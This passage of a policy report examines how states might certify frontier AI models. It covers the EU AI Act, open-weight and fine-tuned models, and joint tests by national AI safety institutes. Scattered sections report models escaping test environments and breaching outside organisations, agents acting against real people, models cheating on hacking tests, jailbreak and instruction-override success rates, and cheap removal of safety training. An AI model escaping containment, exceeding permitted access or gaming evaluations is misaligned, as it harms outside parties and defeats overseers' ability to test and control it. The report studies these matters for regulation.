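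Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds made a similar argument about access to the BBC on 6 December. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

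Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A few days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had said that testing before release should become the norm.

British testing can make a model safer for everyone, even though Reynolds is right that a British law couldn't stop an attacker who uses a model in another country. For example, the AI Security Institute found flaws in GPT-5 that were gone by release. A statutory duty would make such tests depend less on each company's goodwill.

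The warning about access combines two risks. One is that developers would stop selling in Britain. The GovAI figures give some reason to doubt this, since Britain received every top-ranked model on time despite its data protection law, although a testing duty could be a heavier burden. The other is that the institute would lose its early access to unreleased models, and Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator could cause this. The loss would matter because the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

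Voluntary access isn't secure either. According to The Straits Times, the institute lost it in the autumn after a White House request that the administration later reversed. No British testing law had provoked that request. A statutory power would help Britain much more against a reluctant company than against a reluctant American government, because an American developer could leave the British market but could hardly disobey its own government.

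Reynolds objects mainly to Britain acting alone. A developer might give up a market of 70 million people to avoid a test, but it would be much less willing to give up the EU's 450 million as well. Parliament could reduce the risk of developers withdrawing from Britain by passing a testing duty that takes effect only when the EU adopts an equivalent one.

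## Models that are never released, freely downloaded or later modified

So far, Model M's developer has kept control of the weights and sold access to the finished model. Developers also commonly keep models for internal use, publish their weights, or let outside companies retrain them. Each of these arrangements removes a fact that at least one of the three rules depends on.

### A model used only by its developer

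Suppose the developer never sells M or gives outsiders access to it, and its own engineers use M to write software and design experiments. M could still be dangerous, because a thief could copy the weights, an employee could misuse them, or M could attack someone's computers while carrying out a task.

The market rule selects no state because M isn't on sale anywhere. If the rule also counts use, E would certify M when engineers at the developer's office in E used it, but the company could avoid this by cutting off that office's access. A rule based on training still selects A, B and C, and a rule based on hosting selects any state where the company runs M, which might be only A. The headquarters rule works as before.

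Several incidents in 2026 showed that such models can affect outsiders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. The affected organisations were in the same position as state F, because nobody had asked them whether the models were safe enough to run.

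### Whether the AI Act applies before release

The text of the EU AI Act supports two readings. Under one, a developer that only tests a model has no duties yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The duties also fall on the provider, which the Act defines as a company that both develops a model and places it on the market.

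According to the EU AI Act's preamble, providers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define that lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training is complete.

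The Commission told Soares in September that the duties of advanced developers run from the start of pre-training until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

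The same report quotes an unnamed Commission official with a narrower view than the September statement. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The incident had also affected customers in the EU.

The Commission's lifecycle argument is fairly strong for a model that the developer later sells. The guidelines treat all stages of development as one model, so a company that put M on sale in March might have to explain what it did about M's risks the previous summer. The argument is much weaker for a model that never goes on sale, because the developer may never become a provider.

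Under the guidelines, however, an unreleased model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. M might qualify if it checked every security update to the developer's commercial software, but probably not if it only designed experiments. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

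The official's view relies on effects, much as Turkey's claim over the French officer of the *Lotus* did. It gives the EU a reason to investigate after an attack, but nobody can use it to choose a certifier, because the countries an escaped model will affect aren't known in advance.

The Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time in August and has begun by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The two American companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether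 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

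### Who could certify an internal model

Even if the Commission's reading prevails, its power to take a model off the market would not affect a model that isn't on the market. The Commission could fine the developer or restrict its other products. State A could order the developer to stop running M.

An outside regulator may not know that an internal model exists. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, and the Commission has acknowledged this. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

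The developer's headquarters is therefore the best connecting factor for an internal model. California's SB 53 already applies a mild version of this idea by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. To go further and certify such models, A would have to require the certificate before the developer starts using M internally, since there may never be a sale. Host states could help by reporting large training runs, so that A would learn about M even if the developer did not disclose it.

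If A didn't care, E could still refuse to certify the developer's commercial products until A, or another competent authority, had certified the developer's internal models. This would work against a company with many customers in E, but not against a laboratory that sells nothing.

### Weights that anyone can download

If the developer uploads M's weights to a public website and 5,000 people download them in the first week, A could order the developer to remove the file, but the 5,000 copies would still work. By contrast, in June 2026 the US government could cut off everyone's access to Fable in an evening because Anthropic controlled the service.

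Publishing M also removes the protection of filters and customer checks and lets anyone train away its refusals. A would therefore have good grounds to certify an open M only if M gave no meaningful help with weapons even without its safeguards. A would also have to decide before the upload, because withdrawing the certificate later would achieve little.

Under the headquarters rule, A still decides whether to certify M. Under a hosting rule, every state where someone runs a copy would have to certify M, and running a copy takes only two servers. Under a market rule, every state where people can download M or buy access to it would have to certify it.

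Publishing a model's weights helps foreign testers most, because they no longer need permission from the developer or its home state. In September 2025, CAISI, the American testing center, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights its staff could download and run on their own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

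These tests measured compliance rather than uplift. A model may comply with a request to explain a poison but explain it badly, so the 94 percent figure doesn't show how much the model would help a poisoner. CAISI could have measured uplift too, because an institute that has the weights can remove the refusals and give the modified model to volunteers.

The weights still leave some questions open:

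- An institute can't tell from them what the developer trained the model on, or how carefully the developer tested it.
- They don't show what filters the developer uses in its own app, or whether the app runs the same version.
- They contain nothing about the developer's next model, which may be finished but unpublished.

The timing is a bigger problem for certification. CAISI published its results about six weeks after DeepSeek released the newest of the three models and eight months after the oldest. An adverse finding could discourage companies from using the models, but anyone who already had the weights could keep them.

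A foreign institute may also have political reasons to find fault. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance. A laboratory in Brazil could repeat such an institute's tests on a model with open weights, but outsiders would have to take the institute's word for its results on a closed model.

Publication also weakens the argument that having several states test a model gives thieves more copies of the weights to steal. If the developer plans to publish M in 60 days, giving the weights to five institutes now adds little risk. A treaty could require developers to share weights this way for every open-weight release. The risk would return if the institutes concluded that the developer should never publish M, so the developer might prefer to let them test it at its own offices.

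### The developer, the download site and the host

The EU holds the developer responsible for an open-weight model. The European Commission treats the developer as the provider even when the model is uploaded to a repository that another company runs. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk, so M's developer would have the full set of duties. The EU could have trouble collecting a fine from a developer that gives its models away and earns nothing in Europe.

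A download site didn't build the model and may have no one who can evaluate it, so it would be unreasonable to make the site certify every file. But it could easily compare a file's fingerprint with a public list of certified models before letting people download it. If a few popular sites did this, they could keep many casual users from getting uncertified models. They couldn't stop a developer from publishing M on its own website, or people from sharing copies.

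A company that hosts M and sells access is easier to regulate because it has customers, servers and a bank account. It can also add the filters that the file lacks. Under the EU definition, a company that only runs someone else's model isn't that model's provider, although it may have duties for a product it builds on the model. A weapons-assistance ban could go further by requiring any company that sells access to a large open-weight model to use approved filters.

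If 50 of M's 5,000 downloaders were such companies, E could impose its filters on those that sell in E, and B could inspect those with servers in B. The other 4,950 copies could run unnoticed, and an attacker who wanted privacy would use one of them.

The headquarters rule is again the best of the three, but only until M is uploaded. After that, market and host states can regulate the companies that sell access to M, but no connecting factor gives any state control over the private copies. A permissive home state is therefore more dangerous with open weights than with closed ones. If A approved M for publication and D and E thought it too dangerous, D and E could prove their point by testing the file, but they couldn't undo A's decision.

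### A model that another company changes

Suppose that A has certified M. A company in state G, which had no part in the original training, then gets a copy of M's weights and trains them further. Someone has to decide whether A's certificate still covers the altered model.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model in principle becomes a provider with its own duties when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission's website still stated this test in spring 2026.

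Training M took 10²⁷ operations, so the threshold for M is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁶. If the company in G doesn't know M's total and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 100 times lower.

| Change made in G | Operations | Share of M's training | New provider if the company knows M's total | New provider if it can't know or estimate the total |
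|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a filter | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Training away the refusals | About 10¹⁹ | 0.000001% | No | No |
| Adapting M for hospitals | 10²⁴ | 0.1% | No | No |
| Adding a large body of scientific data | 10²⁵ | 1% | No | Yes |
| Retraining M extensively | 4 × 10²⁶ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is odd because the same work makes the company a provider only if it does not know M's size. M's developer could therefore relieve the company of the duties by publishing that number.

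A company that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the altered model's systemic risks, and protect the model from theft. Its technical documents need to cover only the changes. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would be large enough to count.

### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

Removing refusals takes very little computation. In 2024, the researcher Dmitrii Volkov stripped the safety training from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in 30 minutes on a single chip. At the speed assumed for M's training, that is roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. M has about 14 times as many weights, so the same method might take 10¹⁹ operations if the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. The 16 chips that hold one copy of M could finish in about half an hour, using about one thirty-millionth of the computation that would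 make their owner a new provider.

The Commission could still argue that the change significantly affects systemic risk, since the one-third test is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that relied on that statement would have a reasonable defence.

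The Commission set the threshold because a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications by others will change a model's risks. This implies that a developer should foresee the effects of small ones. That makes sense for refusals, because anyone who publishes a model's weights knows that someone will try to remove its refusals. The original developer and its certifier would then have to account for such attempts before release.

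Other small changes are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that the builders of a model may not know how others will fine-tune it or for what purpose. They also argue that computation and model size are often poor proxies for harm. For example, a company that used a thousandth of M's training computation to train it further on virology data might add more dangerous knowledge than one that used a third to train it on novels.

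A certification treaty could consider why M passed instead of relying on computation alone. If M passed because it was harmless even with its safeguards off, removing refusals wouldn't matter, and the company in G would need a new certificate only if it taught M something relevant to weapons. If M passed because its safeguards worked, any change to the weights or filters would suspend the certificate until someone retested the safeguards. Testing refusals costs far less than a new uplift study, but the requirement would still burden thousands of companies making innocent changes.

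### Which state would certify the altered model

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while keeping the weights themselves. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the change. If M's developer keeps the weights and trains them on the customer's data, it will probably remain responsible, and A can examine the modified version along with the original.

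Once the company in G holds the weights, A can no longer control what happens to them. Under the headquarters rule, G certifies the altered model, which works if G has good testers. Where the extra training happens is a poor basis for certification, because the company could rent the chips for an afternoon in any country. The market rule works best here because E can require a certificate for any model on sale to its residents, no matter who changed it or where, and a company that wants customers has to disclose that it is offering one.

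If the company doesn't sell the altered model, the market rule fails, as it does for internal models. G would then be the natural certifier, but it would have to find out that the weights had changed.

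## Whether two institutes testing the same model agree

Whichever state certifies Model M, the others must decide whether to trust its certificate. State E has good reason to accept A's certificate only if E's own testers would have reached a similar result with the same model. If they would have failed a model that A passed, accepting A's certificate lowers E's standard even though no one in E decided to lower it.

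### Score, meaning and acceptable risk

In the earlier hospital example, testers in both states found useful help in 4 of 100 attempts, but D certified M and E refused it because they disagreed about acceptable risk. More testing wouldn't settle that disagreement, and it doesn't have to, because E can apply its own limit to D's figure. Thurnherr (2025) similarly says in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that each jurisdiction may rightly want to set its own risk thresholds, but that institutes should work out from evidence how likely a harm is.

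Testers can also agree on a score and disagree about what it means. E's testers might point out that a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance, 50 independent attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. D's testers might reply that someone who needs M's help can't tell the working answer from the useless ones. That reply is weak for software, which anyone can run to see if it works, and stronger for a pathogen, where trying each wrong answer may take months.

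If the scores themselves differ, E doesn't know which one to compare with its limit. Chance alone will produce some difference. Suppose M can solve 30 percent of a large pool of tasks, and two institutes each test it on 200 tasks drawn at random. Their scores will be within 9 percentage points of each other in about 19 of 20 such comparisons. A 6-point gap could therefore easily be chance, but a 20-point gap would mean that the institutes had done something differently.

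### The pilot of November 2024

The international network of testing institutes has run three joint exercises. All three used models that are now old, so the scores are useful here only as evidence about methods.

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school arithmetic problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that both tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but it wanted to practise working together.

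| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, before joint debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Arithmetic, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On arithmetic, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. With a pass mark of 95 percent, Singapore would have failed the model because of a technical fault and then passed it a few weeks later. The British score would still have been just below the mark, though its margin of error included 95 percent.

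The gap in the reading test had a different cause. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, whereas the Americans had it reason step by step and spent more time refining their instructions. Neither approach was wrong. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do. For a ban on weapons assistance, what the model can do matters most, because a determined attacker will also refine the instructions.

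A low score on a test of dangerous abilities benefits the developer, so a developer that could choose its certifier would prefer the institute that put the least effort into its prompts.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The network published its second exercise in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. They tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, using requests about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and attempts to override the models' instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in each language then judged the same answers. The exercise therefore mostly compared different judgements of the same answers, rather than test results from different institutes.

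*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated judge and human graders disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 8.3 percent in French. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the judge rejected only 41 of those. It never rejected an answer that the human graders had accepted. An institute that relied on this judge would therefore tend to approve models that an institute with human graders would refuse.

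Human graders also differed from one another. When a prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, the model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the English answer was too vague to act on, while the French grader thought someone could use the French one. A Canadian grader pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

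But more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and the other languages came from real differences in the models' answers. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. If A tested M's safeguards only in English, its certificate would be weak evidence of how M behaves in Japanese, and an attacker can choose which language to use.

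The exercise also had a cybersecurity half, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain's institute ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks, in two languages, and on each of 13,000 prompts from a French test. Members analysed the logs together, and because they had agreed on prompts and software at the start, they avoided much of the reconciling the pilot had needed. But only one institute ran these tests, so the exercise did not show whether a second would have obtained the same scores.

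### Agents with tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine members as the language tests, and the United States is not among them.

Half of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of private information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the smaller one in 23 percent. Two automated judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Some tasks were ambiguous even to people. For example, the testers weren't sure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. People and automated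 judges also disagreed about partial compliance. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it, but some automated judges passed it.

The other half tested hacking. Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two sets of puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), with ten attempts at each task. They then changed one setting at a time.

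| What the testers changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Stronger model solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench; weaker model solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature (randomness in choosing words), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Stronger model's Intercode score fell by about 39%; weaker model's changed little |
| Text limit, doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) | Almost none |
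| One programming tool removed | Slight fall, since both models found workarounds |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect overall, though one version cut the weaker model's Intercode score to 50.8% |

Most settings mattered less than the testers had expected, and the choice of puzzles mattered most. Two institutes could therefore follow the same procedure and form opposite impressions of a model because one used harder puzzles.

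Some of the tests were also broken. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 percent of the stronger model's failures and 40 percent of the weaker model's. One puzzle's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which ruined 4 of 10 attempts. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but a certifier that didn't read the transcripts could mistake the resulting failures for evidence that a model was harmless.

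Seah and colleagues pool the three institutes' results, so they show how much a setting can change a score, but not how closely the institutes agree when they use the same settings. The best published evidence on that agreement is still the pilot, despite its arithmetic problems.

### The consensus of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement on testing (MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026)). As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out, evaluators should:

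- decide what a test is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its typical performance
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic
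- consider different languages and cultures

Several of these points address faults found in the joint exercises. None of them specifies a test that every institute should run or a score at which a government should be concerned.

The network left five questions open: whether every test needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm), what to test first when money is short, which information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. The questions about risk models and whole systems matter most for certification. Without a shared risk model, two institutes may interpret the same score differently. A test of M's weights alone would miss its filters and customer checks.

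In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under it, evaluators should apply the same scoring rules to every model they compare, but they may adapt prompts to find the most a model can do. They should also keep full logs and record the model's version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and studies of human uplift, and a certificate under a weapons-assistance ban would depend mostly on these tests and studies.

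### What the tests of 2026 add

No two institutes appear to have published independent results on the same frontier model from 2026. The closest case is the joint American and British evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two institutes published preliminary findings on its hacking abilities on 23 July, a week after its release and before the planned publication of its weights, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They can evidently agree on a method and work quickly, but a shared result can't show whether each would have reached it alone. Neither government had a domestic developer to protect in this case, either.

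Even one institute's results can change within weeks. In May, about a month after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the British institute tested a newer version of the model. That version completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two institutes could both report honestly on "Mythos Preview" and contradict each other because they tested different versions. They could also disagree because they made too few attempts. If the true success rate was 30 percent, an institute that made only three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing no success.

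Scoring has also become harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the British institute checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. An institute that counts a cheat as a failure will report a lower score than one that counts it as a success. It isn't obvious which method is right for a ban on helping with cyberattacks, since finding an unintended way into a system is part of what hackers do.

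Test conditions also change. The British institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after an August incident in which agents with internet access took action against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter limits on that access (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The limits were sensible, but an agent that could look things up freely in July might do worse in October even if it is just as dangerous.

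A test also becomes less useful once models can beat it, as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra did with the British institute's hardest hacking test (Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). When every strong model gets full marks, two institutes will agree easily, but nobody can tell from their results which model is more dangerous.

### Secret questions and classified threats

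Many hacking puzzles are public, so a foreign institute can rerun them, but good questions about pathogens or nerve agents usually have to stay secret. Publishing them would show an attacker which steps are difficult. A developer might also train a model on them, deliberately or not, and a high score would then mean little. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold weapons and cyber question sets and details of how to get around safeguards (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). If A reported that M had answered 31 percent of A's secret questions correctly, E could not judge whether the questions were hard.

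Some reasons for a test may be classified. Suppose A's intelligence service knows that a terrorist group is stuck on one step in making a toxin. A's testers would concentrate on that step and might refuse to certify M for helping with it. E's testers, unaware of the group, might consider the step unimportant and pass M. In the pilot, the institutes found the cause of their disagreement by exchanging code and logs, but here A might be unable to tell E even that a classified reason exists.

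Two institutes may also report different but accurate scores because they have different access to the model. Suppose M refuses 90 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. An institute that can use only the public service would report 8 percent, which doesn't measure what M knows because it counts refusals as failures. If M is equally good at the questions it refuses, an institute with a version without safeguards would report 80 percent.

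Sharing test results is hardest before a model's release, when a certificate would be most useful. Thurnherr advises the American and British institutes not to share pre-release results with the whole network by default, although they might share them with a trusted ally. A leak could help competitors or attackers, and companies might stop cooperating with an institute that shared their secrets.

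### Ways to make results comparable

The easiest remedy is for institutes to agree in advance on prompts, the number of attempts, text limits and scoring rules, and to exchange logs afterwards. In the pilot, fixing the technical faults cut the gap between the American and Singaporean arithmetic scores from 6.5 points to 0.2.

Institutes that use the same methods can also make the same mistakes. If every institute had used the automated judge that missed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers, they would all have agreed on the wrong result. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" for this reason and thinks some duplication is worthwhile. States could standardise the scoring and the records, but let each institute write some of its own prompts.

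Sealed reference tests would check the institutes' accuracy. A trusted body would keep a secret set of questions and have each institute use it to test the same older model, whose score the body already knew. An institute that scored the model far too low would have to find out why before other states relied on its work. The OPCW tests chemistry laboratories in a similar way, by having them identify chemicals in samples without telling them what the samples contain.

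However, hidden abilities may be easier to find in an old model than in a new one, so a good result wouldn't prove that an institute could handle M. The institutes would also need to replace the questions often. If they later used the questions on a closed model running on the developer's computers, the developer could record them. To prevent this, the institutes would need their own copy of the weights or a secure facility that the developer couldn't monitor.

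Observers could solve some of the problems caused by secrecy. E could send two scientists with security clearance to watch A test M. They could read the questions without taking them home, confirm that the safeguards were off and look through the transcripts. If A let them write a tenth of the prompts, they could also see whether a different approach revealed more of the model's capabilities. But A would decide what to show them, and the developer might object to foreigners seeing an unreleased model. Allies could probably arrange such visits, but rivals would find it much harder. Few countries have enough experts to send some to every test.

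### What state E could accept today

E can more readily accept A's finding that M is dangerous than a finding that it is safe. If A's testers report that M wrote working attack software, E can run the software on an isolated computer to check. If they report that M failed, E has to consider whether they used weak prompts, made too few attempts or overlooked a missing file. Most of the faults found in the joint exercises made models look weaker or safer than they were. But a certificate usually depends on a finding that M is safe, either because it can't give meaningful help or because its safeguards hold.

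For an automated test of what M can do, E could reasonably give weight to a favourable result from A if A supplied the exact version, the settings and the full logs. E should also repeat part of the test. Suppose A reports that M failed all 200 tasks, and E's testers choose 20 of them at random and write their own prompts. If M solves 5, E should reject A's result. If M solves none, E has some reassurance, but that outcome would not be very surprising even if M could solve up to about 14 percent of the 200 tasks.

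The evidence doesn't yet justify accepting A's findings on uplift or safeguards without examining them, let alone recognising A's certificates automatically. The institutes have no agreed method for either kind of finding, and the American guidance on uplift is still a draft. When the test questions are also secret, E would need to send observers to A's tests or run its own.

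## Accepting another state's certificate

States routinely accept some of each other's work on aircraft, software and medicines, but they usually promise less than full acceptance. State E's risk in accepting state A's certificate for Model M would depend on what E had promised A.

### From shared results to shared decisions

Suppose a full assessment of M would take E's institute 100 working days, 70 to run tests and 30 to interpret the results and decide. A has already assessed M.

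With information sharing, A sends E its results and methods, and E may use or ignore them. Thurnherr proposes that the American and British institutes share testing standards and software by default, but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, because a leak could show attackers how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

With reliance, E uses some of A's results in place of its own tests but still makes its own decision, and it can stop using them at any time. With mutual recognition of tests, the two states agree in advance which results each must accept, but each still applies its own limit. In the earlier hospital example, E would have to accept D's test result but could still refuse the model.

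Under mutual recognition of certificates, E would have to let M in, because it would be accepting D's limit along with D's tests. The last option is joint assessment, in which testers from both states examine M together.

| Arrangement | What E gives up | Days E might still need (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Nothing | 95 |
| Reliance | First-hand evidence on whatever it doesn't test | 60 |
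| Mutual recognition of tests | The right to repeat agreed tests routinely | 30 |
| Mutual recognition of certificates | Its own decision and its own limit on risk | 1 |
| Joint assessment | Sole control over methods and timing | 50 |

Most of the saving comes from recognising tests. Recognising certificates as well would save E another 29 days, but E would no longer decide how much danger its residents face. The developer also gains most from E recognising tests, since it would no longer have to give E's testers a version of M without safeguards.

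American drug regulation includes both the weaker and the stronger promise. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), from Congress's auditors, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has confidentiality commitments with some foreign regulators. These let the FDA exchange information about factory inspections with them but don't commit either side to recognising the other's inspections. The FDA's mutual recognition agreements with European regulators include that commitment.

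### Aircraft designs

An aircraft maker gets its first type certificate, which approves a design, from the authority for the place where it is based. Boeing applies to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Airbus to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). This is roughly a headquarters rule. To sell across the Atlantic, the maker also needs the other authority's approval, but an agreement in force since 2011 limits how much of the first authority's work the second repeats.

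The aviation training company Sassofia (2026) describes three degrees of acceptance on the European side. For minor repairs and some standard parts, the maker doesn't need to apply to EASA. For "basic" projects, EASA issues its own certificate based on the foreign one, without a technical review. For the rest, EASA examines the design itself, in as much depth as a risk assessment calls for.

The FAA has a similar system for European designs. In a basic case, it should issue the type certificate within 20 working days of receiving a complete application, according to the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain EASA Type Certificate* (2019). No one seems to have published how many hours this saves, but certifying a new airliner from scratch takes years.

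The two authorities have widened acceptance gradually. Their 2017 revision extended it to all repair designs, removed the last restrictions on approvals of standard equipment, and created the basic route for piston engines and propellers, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017). The revision took effect six months after signing so that both sides could train their staff. Trust can also decline, as it did after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

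Aviation authorities negotiate terms in pairs, after studying each other's work, rather than joining a common agreement. Britain and the EU, for example, accept some of each other's design certificates outright. For other certificates, the second authority makes its own decision but uses the first one's tests and inspections as far as practicable (Sofema Online's *Considerations Related to Technical Implementation Procedures Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*).

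E could sort changes to M in the same way. It might accept a stricter filter without an application, approve a new version with no added dangerous knowledge on A's word, and examine a new model itself. As with models that other companies retrain, E would have to sort changes by what changed rather than by how much computation the change took. The 20-day wait would also matter more for M than for an airliner, which may sell for decades. If M were on the market for only six months before its successor arrived, the wait would take up about 15 percent of that time.

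### Security-tested software

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and bank card chips. They are the closest precedent for AI because certifiers examine software that attackers will try to break, and because national security agencies often run the certification schemes.

A manufacturer first writes down what its product is supposed to protect and against what threats. A licensed laboratory, usually private, tests those claims, and a government certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The standard has seven assurance levels. At level 2, the laboratory studies the design, repeats some of the manufacturer's tests and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills and resources could exploit. At level 4 it also examines source code, and at level 7 the manufacturer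 must supply formal mathematical arguments about the design.

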